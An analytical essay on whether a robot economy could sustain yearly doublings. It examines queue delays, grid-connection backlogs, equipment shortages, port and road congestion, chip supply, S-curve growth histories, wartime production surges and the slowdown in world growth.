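| Share of time in use | Average wait, one berth | Average wait, ten berths |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 day | 10 minutes |
| 90% | 9 days | 16 hours |
| 95% | 19 days | 1.7 days |
| 99% | 99 days | 9.6 days |

Ships wait because they arrive in bunches. The port clears the backlog in time when it would otherwise be idle, and going from 90% to 95% use halves that time. If ships arrived at regular intervals and each took exactly a day to unload, none would wait even at 99% use.

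The larger port has much shorter waits because a late or slow ship holds up only one berth in ten. So a network that expands in step with its traffic should have shorter delays as it grows. A robot economy would risk running its networks too full, because much of the speed in Binder's fastest estimates comes from running every plant day and night.

When ships arrive faster than a port can unload them, the queue keeps growing. A port that can unload 100 ships a week but receives 110 has 200 waiting after 20 weeks, and the next arrival waits two weeks. If arrivals then fall to 90 a week, the queue takes another 20 weeks to clear.

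In a growing economy, orders for a product can stay ahead of its makers' capacity for years. If both double at the same pace, the wait settles at a constant length:

wait = doubling time × log₂(orders ÷ capacity)

The same proportional shortage causes much shorter waits in a fast-growing economy. When orders run 50% ahead of capacity, buyers wait seven months if both double every year. If both double every 35 years, as in a rich economy today, the wait is 20 years, though most buyers would give up long before then. But if orders double every year and capacity only every two years, the wait gets a year longer every year, until buyers find a substitute or the economy slows to the rate at which capacity grows.

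### How a power plant joins the grid

In most of the United States, a developer who wants to connect a power plant to the high-voltage grid sends a request to the local utility or regional grid operator and joins a queue. Engineers study how the plant would change the flow of power and which lines or substations would need upgrading. After signing an agreement that sets out who pays for the upgrades, the developer builds the plant and starts selling power.

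Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tracks the queues of plants waiting to connect to the grid every year. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025) found that a typical plant completed in 2008 had waited 22 months between requesting a connection and starting commercial operation. The wait was 36 months for plants completed in 2015 and 55 months for those completed in 2024.

At the end of 2025, developers were asking to connect 2,061 gigawatts of power plants and storage to the grid, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of the laboratory's 2026 edition. That is more than one and a half times the capacity of all the power plants in the country. Most of it will never be built. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. More than 40% of projects drop out even after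 signing an agreement. If 13% of the current queue is built, American capacity will grow by about a fifth, far short of one doubling.

### A longer queue on a grid that barely grew

American electricity generation rose by only about 5% between 2008 and 2024, while the typical wait for a grid connection became two and a half times as long. Growth in the size of the system therefore can't explain the longer wait. The number of requests and the rules for handling them explain much more.

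Regulators designed the grid-connection process in 2003 for a small number of large plants (Seel 2025, *Queued Up*). Solar and battery developers then sent in thousands of requests, many speculative, because a place in the queue was valuable and cost little. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, blames the delays mainly on the first-come, first-served rule, which leaves valuable projects stuck behind less important ones.

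Withdrawals make the delays worse. Suppose five projects need a $100 million line and each agrees to pay $20 million. If two drop out, the other three owe about $33 million each, and one of them may leave as well. Engineers have to redo their studies after each withdrawal. *Right on Queue*, a report by the environmental group Clean Air Task Force, notes that most developers now have to pay the whole cost of upgrades, and that this discourages new generation.

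The most extreme delay was administrative. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, stopped accepting new connection requests for four years while it cleared its backlog. When it reopened in 2026, it received 811 requests (Zhang, 2026, *More than 800 generation projects seek to connect to PJM*). PJM now expects its studies to take one to two years. For an earlier group of projects, the three rounds of the main grid study took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days, or 15 months in total, based on figures in PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026). The group shrank from 306 projects to 130 during the process.

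The backlog has started to clear. The national queue peaked at nearly 2,600 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and had fallen to 1,919 by June 2026, according to *Queues Are Healing* (2026) by Interconnection.fyi, a company that tracks requests. Plants completed in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 in 2025. New rules may not be the reason, since most of those plants joined the queue around 2021, before the rules took effect. In June the trade group Advanced Energy United saw no evidence yet that operators were processing requests faster, as Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform*. A better sign is that weak projects are leaving sooner. Developers who withdrew in early 2026 had spent 21 months in the queue, compared with 40 months for those who withdrew in 2024.

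### What remains when the paperwork is gone

Part of the wait to connect is for new equipment. The first plants in an area use spare capacity on existing lines. Once that is gone, the next plant needs a new line or a bigger transformer, so its cost jumps. Rand and colleagues list these upgrade costs among the likely reasons for the wave of withdrawals in 2024.

Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, connects a plant after studying mainly the local equipment it needs, then reduces the plant's output whenever the wider network is congested. Under this "connect and manage" approach, developers get connected sooner but lose some sales during congestion. Some of the waiting elsewhere is therefore a choice about who bears the risk of congestion.

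China offers a rough measure of how fast a large grid can expand. Its National Energy Administration reported that the country connected about 357 gigawatts of wind and solar power in 2024, equal to more than a quarter of all American generating capacity. Total Chinese capacity grew by 14.6% that year, far faster than in any American region recently. At that rate it doubles about every five years. A robot economy that doubled every year would need capacity to double five times as fast, although China was building to meet its customers' demand rather than as fast as it could.

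If every piece of new capital in Binder's economy had to wait 22 months before it could start work, the lag equation implies that the economy would double about every 21 months instead of every 11. With a 55-month wait, a doubling would take 33 months. These figures are too pessimistic, because builders could order the power connection early and work on the factory while they waited. But queues would still greatly slow a robot economy if its owners kept today's American rules.

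### Data centres at the front door

Grid operators call data centres, factories and other very big customers large loads. Connecting one to the grid is similar to connecting a power plant. The developer applies to the local utility, and engineers check whether the lines and power plants can serve the load at the busiest hour of the year. The developer may then have to wait for upgrades.

Many of these requests are also speculative. Developers often ask several utilities to power the same data centre and build where they get power first. *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026), an article by the investment firm Nexithon Technologies, reports that Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas, held requests for 293 gigawatts of data centres in September 2026, although its system has never carried more than 33.3 gigawatts. When Texas asked utilities which requests deserved priority, Oncor put forward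 only 45 gigawatts. ERCOT plans to audit developers' claims in December.

PJM's shortage shows how hard it is to tell real demand from duplicates. Its auction for power in 2028–29 fell 6,831 megawatts short of the capacity it wanted. *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) attributes the gap to large loads growing faster than new supply. PJM planned an emergency purchase to fill it. Utilities then lowered their forecasts of large loads, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated that the purchase could shrink to as little as 630 megawatts, less than a tenth of the shortfall, according to Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026).

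To speed up grid connections for large electricity users, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in June 2026 ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify or reform their rules for these customers. The orders cover faster studies, who pays for new lines, customers that build their own power plants, and services for customers that can cut their use at busy times. The orders changed no rules by themselves, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026).

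The rewriting has been slow. In October FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to cut off large loads in emergencies if they had not brought new generation with them, because the plan intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November five of the six operators filed proposed reforms (Patel 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed to study new plants and new large loads together in a single one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*), which it says would halve the present two-year timeline.

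### Why builders bring their own power

Data centre developers care far more about delays in getting power than about its price. PJM is prepared to pay up to $555 per megawatt per day, on average, for new capacity in its emergency purchase. Gillett expects Stargate, the OpenAI campus in Abilene, Texas, to draw 1.2 gigawatts and cost well over $40 billion. A customer that size would pay about $243 million a year at PJM's maximum price, or 0.6% of the cost of the campus. If the equipment has a useful life of five years, leaving the finished campus idle for one of them would waste about $8 billion.

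So developers generate their own power. A private gas plant for the same campus might cost $3 billion, at about $2,500 per kilowatt, which is much less than a year's delay would cost. Elon Musk's xAI used gas turbines on trailers to start its first Memphis data centre in 2024, and says the site was running 122 days after work began. Environmental lawyers objected that xAI was running many of the turbines without air permits, which protect the neighbours, so some of that speed came from skipping the rules.

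Other customers accept a less reliable connection. In December 2025, FERC told PJM to offer new services to data centres beside power plants. One lets them draw power sooner if they accept that PJM can interrupt it, and another could spare sites with enough generation of their own from paying for upgrades, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*.

A robot economy could even do without most of the shared grid. Factories with their own solar panels and batteries on site wouldn't need a grid connection, so the thousandth site would take no longer to power than the first. Each site would need more storage and spare capacity, because it couldn't draw power from its neighbours. That would raise the cost of new capital by a roughly constant amount, so growth would slow once but wouldn't keep slowing as the economy got bigger.

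The shared grid's higher prices are also a poor guide to the real cost of expansion. Data centres accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in capacity charges from PJM's last four auctions (Howland 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Much of that money goes to the owners of existing plants. It is a scarcity rent, like the rent on the best land in Ricardo's theory. It uses up no extra steel or concrete, and it would fall if new plants could open quickly.

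### Turbines and transformers

A data centre that generates its own power avoids the wait for a grid connection but then has to wait for turbines. GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of the world's large gas turbines, said in December 2025 that it expected to end the year with about 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations. It planned to reach an output of 20 gigawatts a year in 2026, and at that rate the orders and reservations would take about four years to fill.

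Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, have similar problems. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that the average lead time rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, and that the largest units could take up to four years. Building a large transformer takes about three months, so nearly all of the lead time is spent in the queue.

The shortage has spread to other equipment. Batteries have become cheap, but Slashdot's *Supply Chain Issues Delaying US Grid Batteries' Installation* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, says that utilities are struggling to get the equipment needed to connect them. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) also reports shortages of skilled workers and opposition from local residents. PJM has signed agreements for 51 gigawatts of generation, but its *Over 700 New Generation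 Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) says that many of these projects are not being built, or are going slowly, because of state permits and supply shortages.

Manufacturers are wary of doubling their factories because earlier booms ended badly, not because physics or government rules prevent it. Turbine makers expanded for an American gas boom around 2000, and orders collapsed a few years later. A factory takes years to build and decades to pay for itself, so a maker who believes that half of today's orders are duplicates will add little capacity. PJM's shrinking forecast suggests that this belief may be right.

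A robot economy might have less of this problem. If everyone expected output to double every year, a new turbine factory would pay for itself before a slump was likely. The economy would also end the shortage of skilled workers by building more robots. But owners would have to believe in the boom before they expanded, so these backlogs would probably be worst during the first doubling or two.

If orders for transformers suddenly rose to four times the industry's capacity early on, and orders and capacity then both doubled every year, buyers would wait two years under the wait formula. To shorten the wait, transformer makers would have to grow faster than the rest of the economy for a while. That is possible for a small industry, and in Binder's model of the transition, machinery output doubles within months.

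### The port backlog of 2021

During the pandemic, Americans spent less on restaurants and travel and more on furniture, electronics and exercise bikes. The neighbouring ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach handled about 20 million container units in 2021, 18% more than in 2019. Container ships rarely had to wait for a berth before the pandemic, but on 9 January 2022 the Marine Exchange of Southern California, which monitors ship traffic there, counted 109 in the queue. Ships were waiting more than two weeks at the time.

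An 18% rise in traffic increased delays from almost nothing to weeks, as the queue formula would predict for ports that were already busy. The delays then tied up ships, docks and truck trailers, which made the congestion worse. If a ship's round trip across the Pacific takes six weeks and it then waits two and a half weeks, the same fleet carries about 30% less cargo. Warehouses were full, so containers sat on docks and trailers.

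Prices rose much more than traffic did. The average cost of shipping a 40-foot container on the main world routes went from about $1,400 in 2019 to more than $10,000 in September 2021, according to the consultancy Drewry. In *Shipping Costs and Inflation* (2022), Carrière-Swallow and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund estimated that a doubling of freight rates raises inflation by about 0.7 percentage points over the next year or so.

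Rules caused a small part of the trouble. A Long Beach zoning rule stopped many truck yards from stacking empty containers more than two high, which left trailers stuck under the containers. The city relaxed the rule in October 2021. Berths, cranes and warehouse space were the larger constraint, and the ports could not build more of them in a year.

The backlog cleared without much new construction. Imports fell in 2022, the queue off Los Angeles was gone by November, and by early 2023 the price of shipping a container was back below $2,000. The episode is a good example of a temporary shortage but weak evidence about a robot economy, where demand would not fall back and ports would have to build to catch up. The 2021 surge did not show how fast they could do that.

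### New roads fill up

Roads give better evidence on permanent growth. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, compared American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. Cities build roads where they expect traffic, so a simple comparison could confuse cause and effect. Duranton and Turner therefore predicted each area's roads from a 1947 highway plan, railway routes of 1898 and the paths of early explorers, which should affect modern traffic only through the roads.

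"The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion" (Duranton and Turner, 2011) found that 10% more lane-kilometres of interstate highway led to about 10% more kilometres driven, so new lanes did not relieve congestion. Residents drove more, people moved to the area and lorries made more trips. Lorries accounted for 19–29% of the extra traffic. More public transport had no measurable effect on traffic either, because other drivers took the road space freed by people who switched to it.

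This result is neutral for a robot economy. If twice as much road carries twice as much traffic at the same speed, each tonne of freight takes as long to deliver as before. Congestion stays the same as long as builders keep adding roads. Congestion is mainly a result of policy, since most roads are free to use even at the busiest hour. A toll that rose with traffic would move some journeys to the night, when robot lorries could drive as easily as by day.

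Distance is a more plausible reason for freight costs to rise with size. If an industrial region spreads over 16 times as much land, the average journey within it becomes about four times as long. If freight starts at 5% of the cost of new capacity, it would rise to 20% of that original cost, and a doubling would then take 15% longer than at the start. Self-driving lorries and more rail would offset some of the increase. The economy could also avoid it by adding regions instead of enlarging them, provided each had its own steel mills and machine shops.

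### The memory shortage of 2026

AI data centres need many memory chips. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the world's available memory capacity, according to the market researcher IDC. The resulting shortage has raised the prices of phones and computers.

The memory shortage has similar causes to the turbine shortage. Memory makers lost a lot of money during a glut in 2023 and cut their investment, and a new chip plant takes years to build and equip. AI data centres also use a type of memory that needs about three times as much silicon per unit of storage as ordinary memory. The shortage should ease as new plants open, but nobody knows whether AI companies' orders will have doubled again by then.

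For now, AI companies get their chips partly by outbidding other buyers. A robot economy could do the same at first, diverting chips from phones, games and cars. But if AI already takes half of the memory supply, taking the other half would allow only one more doubling, and after that every extra chip would have to come from a new plant.

### Would chips hold back a robot economy?

A reader of the first part of Binder's series thought that doubling the output of the most advanced chips might be the main bottleneck to doubling physical capital, and could be hard to do every year with current technology. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of physical capital to matter that much, even if they cost far more than he assumes. He also thought that building more plants at once could make up for long lead times, as Davidson did about mines.

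The figures support Binder's point about size. World chip sales were about $630 billion in 2024, or 0.6% of world output. Even in his case where robots and computing cost ten times as much, the growth rate drops once and does not keep falling.

The reader answered that everything depends on whether extra spending can overcome the difficulty of enormously expanding a very complex industry with long lead times, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck at the fourth doubling instead of the first. This is a serious point, because an input can be a tiny share of costs and still stop production if nothing can replace it. Chips are cheap relative to what they do because there have been enough of them.

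How long a chip factory takes to build depends partly on regulation. Exyte, a German company that builds them, says one takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. In an economy that doubled every year, chipmakers would need to have twice their operating capacity under construction at the Taiwanese pace, and eight times at the American pace. Either would be affordable, because the industry is only 0.6% of the economy.

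Making more of the machines inside the plants is harder. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints circuits with light of a very short wavelength. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines, and it depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors. ASML sold 53 of the machines in 2023 and 44 in 2024. The drop shows that customers' orders limited sales in those years, so the figures are not much help in judging how fast ASML could expand if it had to. The Dutch government also bars ASML from selling the machines to China.

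Another commenter thought this kind of lithography might be hard to expand quickly, but that making more of the older chips with larger features would be very doable. Older chips use more electricity for the same work, so a shortage of advanced ones would make computing more expensive and require more power plants, but it wouldn't cause a halt.

Better software could also fill the gap. If the supply of advanced chips doubled only every two years while the rest of the economy doubled every year, after four years there would be four times as many chips for 16 times as many factories and robots. The gap would close if the computing AI models need for the same task halved every two years, and recently the cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen much faster than that. Binder's calculation leaves out these gains because he holds technology fixed.

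Binder conceded that he had not studied chips in detail, and that the broad industry groups in his capital data could hide a bottleneck. Until someone analyzes chips separately, the case against a chip bottleneck rests on the industry's small size and the number of ways around it. These are good reasons to expect a delay in the early doublings, but they don't suggest that the delay would grow with each doubling.

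## Growth histories of industries

Records of whole industries are the most direct evidence on whether doubling times lengthen with size, because they cover decades, while each surge in demand for power, freight or chips lasts only a few years.

### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

The standard S-curve, also called the logistic curve, describes growth towards a ceiling:

size = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r × (t − t₀)))

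K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate at the start, and t₀ is the time when size reaches half the ceiling. The growth rate at any moment is r × (1 − size ÷ K). While an industry is a tiny fraction of K, the part in brackets is almost 1, so growth looks exponential whatever the ceiling is.

The table follows three imaginary industries that each start with one factory and at first double every year.

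| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 factories | Ceiling of 1,000 factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 126 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

After five years, the two industries with ceilings differ in size by only 3%, although one has ten times as much room to grow. Ordinary measurement errors would hide the difference.

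*Electricity in international comparison* (2025) recommends dividing an innovation's size by how much it can still grow before reaching its ceiling, because that ratio grows exponentially all the way up a logistic curve. The method works only if the ceiling is known. *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023) uses the total number of cars on the road as the ceiling. Sunlight sets a similar known ceiling for a robot economy, but nobody has a number for a ceiling set by ore or coordination.

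Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, tested how far off a forecast can be when it assumes the wrong growth curve. They fitted curves to world data up to 2015 and compared the forecasts for 2023 with the actual figures. An exponential curve predicted that solar would supply 12% of the world's electricity, and an S-curve predicted 1.5%. The actual share was 5.3%.

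### The usual shape

*Growth* (2019), by the energy scientist Vaclav Smil, surveys growth in everything from bacteria to empires. According to Coyle's *Growth and civilisation*, the book's common thread is that physical limits make almost everything follow an S-curve. The book's examples include sunflowers, the size of American houses and the spread of mobile phones (Curtis, *An uncertain growth*, 2020), as well as the seating capacity of the largest airliners and the number of passengers on Japan's trains (Resilience's review, *Growth by Vaclav Smil*, 2019).

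One measure of an industry can level off while the industry keeps growing. Airliners have cruised at about the same speed since 1958, as Smil notes in *Moore's Curse* (IEEE Spectrum). But air traffic has multiplied since then and still seems to have room to grow.

The largest statistical study is more precise about the shape. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford thesis, started with 1,362 records and kept 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones, that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceilings. After rescaling, a single curve explained 93% of the variation. Growth on it slows earlier than on the logistic curve:

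growth rate = r × (1 − (size ÷ K)^(2/3))

At a tenth of its ceiling, a typical technology grows 22% more slowly than it did initially, compared with 10% on the logistic curve. The table applies both curves to a robot economy that starts nine doublings below its ceiling and takes a year to double for the first time.

| Doubling | Logistic curve | Typical technology |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
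| Third | 12 months | 12 months |
| Fifth | 13 months | 13 months |
| Sixth | 13 months | 15 months |
| Seventh | 15 months | 17 months |
| Eighth | 19 months | 24 months |

The eight doublings take about ten years on the typical curve. An economy that followed this curve would slow down as sceptics expect, but its doublings would not become noticeably longer until it had grown to about 30 times its starting size.

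However, this is a weak reason to expect a robot economy to follow the same curve. Wagenvoort left out every technology that was still growing fast, so the sample can't show how many industries level off. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito studied about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries. They found that technologies don't spread logistically once the data include how intensively each person uses them, as well as how many people use them. The number of people who own a lathe has an obvious ceiling, but a robot economy would grow mostly by increasing the number of machines each owner runs, which has no obvious ceiling.

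### Slowdowns that did not last

*National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2021) fitted S-curves to wind and solar growth in each of the 60 largest electricity markets. Most countries where growth had become steady were already past their fastest year. At the peak, a typical country added enough onshore wind in a year to supply 0.8% of its electricity, or enough solar to supply 0.6%. Countries that started later did not grow faster at their peak, even though they could buy cheaper equipment.

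Larger countries also had lower peaks. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, wind reached 2.6% a year in Ireland and solar 1.8% in Chile, but large countries rarely exceeded 1.5% for wind and 1.1% for solar. Size itself may slow growth, but the difference may also reflect arithmetic, since one big project is a larger share of a small grid.

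Five years later, Jakhmola and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, found that many slowdowns were temporary. Growth in Greece, the Netherlands, Australia and China sped up again after an apparent peak, and the later burst was faster than the first. In Mexico, the United States, India and Japan, later bursts were no faster. Changes in subsidies, market rules and grid investment often triggered the later bursts. A single S-curve fitted after the first peak would have wrongly predicted that growth was nearly over.

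Forecasters still disagree about how far solar power is from its ceiling. Wagenvoort estimates that it has reached between 0.3% and 14% of its final size, which leaves three to eight doublings. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) gives a central forecast of about 85,000 terawatt-hours of solar electricity a year by 2050, within a range of 18,000 to 290,000. Jakhmola and colleagues expect solar to supply 21% of the world's electricity by then, or about 13,000 terawatt-hours if total supply doubles, which is less than a sixth of the other central forecast.

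Even the higher figure implies longer doubling times. Solar output was about 1,900 terawatt-hours in 2024, so reaching 85,000 would take five and a half doublings in 26 years, or nearly five years each. The most recent doublings took about two and a half years.

Oil is an older example of an industry outgrowing its supposed ceiling. The geoscientist M. King Hubbert correctly forecast that American oil output would peak around 1970, and his bell-shaped curve showed it falling back to its 1940 level by 2015. Drillers then learned to extract oil from shale, and in 2018 output passed the 1970 peak. Smil uses the case to warn against forecasting from fitted curves. Desrochers (2020), who finds Smil too pessimistic, argues in *The Paradoxical Malthusian* that people have long got round such limits by combining things in new ways. Smil's warning also applies to rapid take-offs, such as those of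 British coal mining and Japan's post-war economy, which later stopped growing.

### Steel, cars, solar panels and electric cars

These approximate figures show how differently four industries grew. They are for yearly output of steel and cars, total installed solar capacity, and yearly sales of electric cars, including plug-in hybrids.

| Industry | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
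| Steel, world | 1870–1900 | 0.5 to 28 million tonnes | 5 years |
| | 1950–1973 | 190 to 700 million | 12 years |
| | 1973–2000 | 700 to 850 million | Nearly a century |
| | 2000–2013 | 850 to 1,650 million | 14 years |
| | 2013–2025 | 1,650 to 1,850 million | 73 years |
| Cars, United States | 1900–1910 | 4,200 to 181,000 | 22 months |
| | 1910–1920 | 181,000 to 1.9 million | 3 years |
| | 1920–1929 | 1.9 to 4.5 million | 7 years |
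| Solar panels, world | 2000–2010 | 1.2 to 40 gigawatts | 2 years |
| | 2010–2020 | 40 to 770 gigawatts | 2.3 years |
| | 2020–2024 | 770 to 2,200 gigawatts | 2.6 years |
| Electric cars, world | 2015–2020 | 0.55 to 3 million | 2 years |
| | 2020–2022 | 3 to 10 million | 14 months |
| | 2022–2025 | 10 to more than 20 million | 3 years |

Each doubling of American car output took longer than the last. By 1929 Americans owned about 23 million cars, and the country had 30 million households. World steel output didn't follow the same pattern. It barely grew for a generation after 1973, then nearly doubled in 13 years as China built cities, railways and factories.

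Solar power comes closest in the table to steady doubling. Capacity grew about 1,800-fold in 24 years, almost 11 doublings, and the doubling time lengthened by only around 3% with each one. However, panel makers were drawing on a far larger economy. Solar growth may also be about to slow. Builders installed roughly 650 gigawatts in 2025, only about a tenth more than in 2024. If installations stayed at that level, the next doubling of capacity would take more than four years.

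### Robots

The record for robots themselves depends heavily on the type. Epoch AI estimates output in 2025 and the recent doubling time for five kinds.

| Robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

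Humanoid output is growing fastest, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want them for research or marketing rather than for work. Extending the trend to 2031 gives about 75 million humanoids a year, which Epoch AI itself calls speculative. Its researchers trust the trend for four-legged robots more because customers use those for inspection and security.

Robotic arms are a mature product. Manufacturers were already making close to hundreds of thousands a year in the 1990s. After a long plateau, Chinese factories started a second wave of growth in the 2010s, much as Chinese construction did for steel. The eight-year doubling time reflects demand for arms that do a narrow range of tasks, so it is weak evidence about demand for a robot that could do most physical jobs.

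If such a robot existed, the supply of parts would limit production before demand did. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, gears that lower a motor's speed to increase its force. Epoch AI calculates that the world's present output of the scarcest kinds would supply about 500,000 humanoids a year, 30 times the number made in 2025. At the current growth rate, humanoid makers would reach that limit in about two and a half years. But reducers don't need the extreme precision of computer chips, and Epoch AI thinks that reducer makers could expand output 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged.

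### What wartime demand did

To estimate how fast robot production could grow if robots suddenly became much more useful, Epoch AI looked at cases where government demand for a product surged. The table shows Epoch AI's figures converted into doubling times of yearly output.

| Case | Before the surge | During the surge |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 3 years | 8 months |
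| American tanks, Second World War | 9 months | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 2.5 years | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | No growth | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 7 years | 2.5 years |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | No growth | 16 months |

In the most comparable cases, the surge multiplied the annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. American fighter output, for example, had been growing 1.25-fold a year and then grew 2.8-fold, a ratio of 2.2. A similar surge would let makers of drones, arms and wheeled robots double output every 10 to 16 months.

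These cases show that factories run by people can double their output in under a year when buyers want everything they make, but not that a whole economy can. Governments took the workers, steel and factories from other uses, and car plants switched to making tanks and aircraft. America's total output nearly doubled between 1939 and 1944, a doubling time of about five years, even with millions of unemployed people to put to work.

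Epoch AI thinks production of humanoid robots could plausibly reach 5–10 million a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. Output would have to double every six to eight months, starting from about 200,000 a year. If each robot did the physical work of four people, as Binder assumes, ten million of them would add about 1% to the world's workforce. Epoch's estimate leaves out robots that help to build more robots, so it covers growth before a robot economy exists, not the economy's later doublings.

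### Buyers who have enough

Most industries slow down when their customers have what they want, which is the strongest reason to doubt that these histories apply to a robot economy. A household with two cars rarely buys a third. But in a robot economy that reinvests its output, there would be demand for more machine tools as long as each one produced more than it cost.

That removes only one cause of S-curves. *Beyond 2050* (2025) gives three reasons why solar power may level off: energy demand could stabilise, builders could use up the best sites, and grids could struggle to absorb more power. Only the first depends on buyers having enough. Equipment that producers buy can also reach saturation. Wagenvoort gives the example of railways, where each new line leaves fewer profitable routes. A growing robot economy would need more freight capacity and might escape this limit by running more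 trains on the same routes, but some of its infrastructure would still earn less with each addition.

In several industries, supply set the ceiling while buyers wanted more:

- **Wild fish.** The world catch rose from about 20 million tonnes in 1950 to about 90 million in the mid-1990s and has stayed near that level, because the sea can't replace fish any faster. Fish farms met the rest of the demand, and by 2022 they were producing more than the fishing fleets.
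- **Natural rubber.** Japan's conquests in 1942 cut off most of America's supply. The United States went from making a few thousand tonnes of synthetic rubber in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944.
- **Solar-grade silicon.** A shortage pushed the price above $400 a kilogram in 2008. New plants opened, and by 2012 it was below $30. Solar capacity still doubled about every two years during that decade.
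- **American hydropower.** Builders had used most of the good dam sites by the 1980s, and capacity has hardly grown since. Other power plants supplied the growth in demand.

In each case a substitute or new factories overcame the limit, which supports the view that the same would happen in a robot economy. But this took about three years for rubber and decades for fish. An economy that doubled every year would double about three times even in the fastest case, so it would need to start developing each substitute long before the shortage arrived. Fish farmers could also draw on land, feed and energy from outside the fishing industry, whereas an economy covering the whole Earth would have no outside source.

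The Soviet Union came closest to an economy that used its own output to expand production. Planners put much of the country's steel and machinery into more heavy industry, regardless of consumer demand. Growth still slowed, from nearly 6% a year in the 1950s to about 2% in the 1980s. The economists William Easterly and Stanley Fischer concluded in 1995 that the main cause was diminishing returns. Capital grew much faster than the workforce, and machines were a poor substitute for workers in Soviet industry. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at about 0.4.

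Poor planning and military spending may have contributed to the Soviet slowdown, but the case still suggests that reinvestment doesn't keep growth from slowing when one necessary input grows more slowly than the others. In the Soviet Union that input was labour, which a robot economy could manufacture. If land were as hard to replace as Soviet workers, the growth theory calculations imply that doubling times would lengthen severely within the first ten doublings.

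### The slowdown in world growth since the 1960s

Sceptics also point to the world economy, which grew by more than 5% a year in the 1960s and has grown by about 3% a year since 1980. Hyperbolic models, in which a bigger economy always grows faster, fit earlier centuries fairly well but predicted far more growth than the world has had in the past few decades.

Measured by doubling times, this slowdown looks large at first and small afterward. World output took about 14 years to double after 1960, and the next two doublings took about 24 years each. If size alone were slowing growth, the third doubling should have taken longer than the second.

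Slower population growth accounts for roughly half of the fall in the growth rate. The world's population was growing by about 2.1% a year in the late 1960s and now grows by about 0.9%. Western Europe and Japan had also grown fast after the war by catching up with American technology, and that source of growth ran out. A robot economy could build workers as fast as it built factories, so slower population growth would not hold it back.

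The sceptics reply that machines have been taking over work for decades without speeding up growth, and that there is no obvious point at which this should change. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines came to do most tasks in American private business while growth slowed, which supports the first claim. But people still did some essential tasks, so past automation is a poor test of an economy in which machines do everything.

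Output per person also grows more slowly than it did in the 1960s, and this half of the slowdown is harder to dismiss. A robot economy would need better technology to offset poorer ore and scarcer land, and world data since 1973 show no sign that technology automatically improves faster as an economy gets larger.
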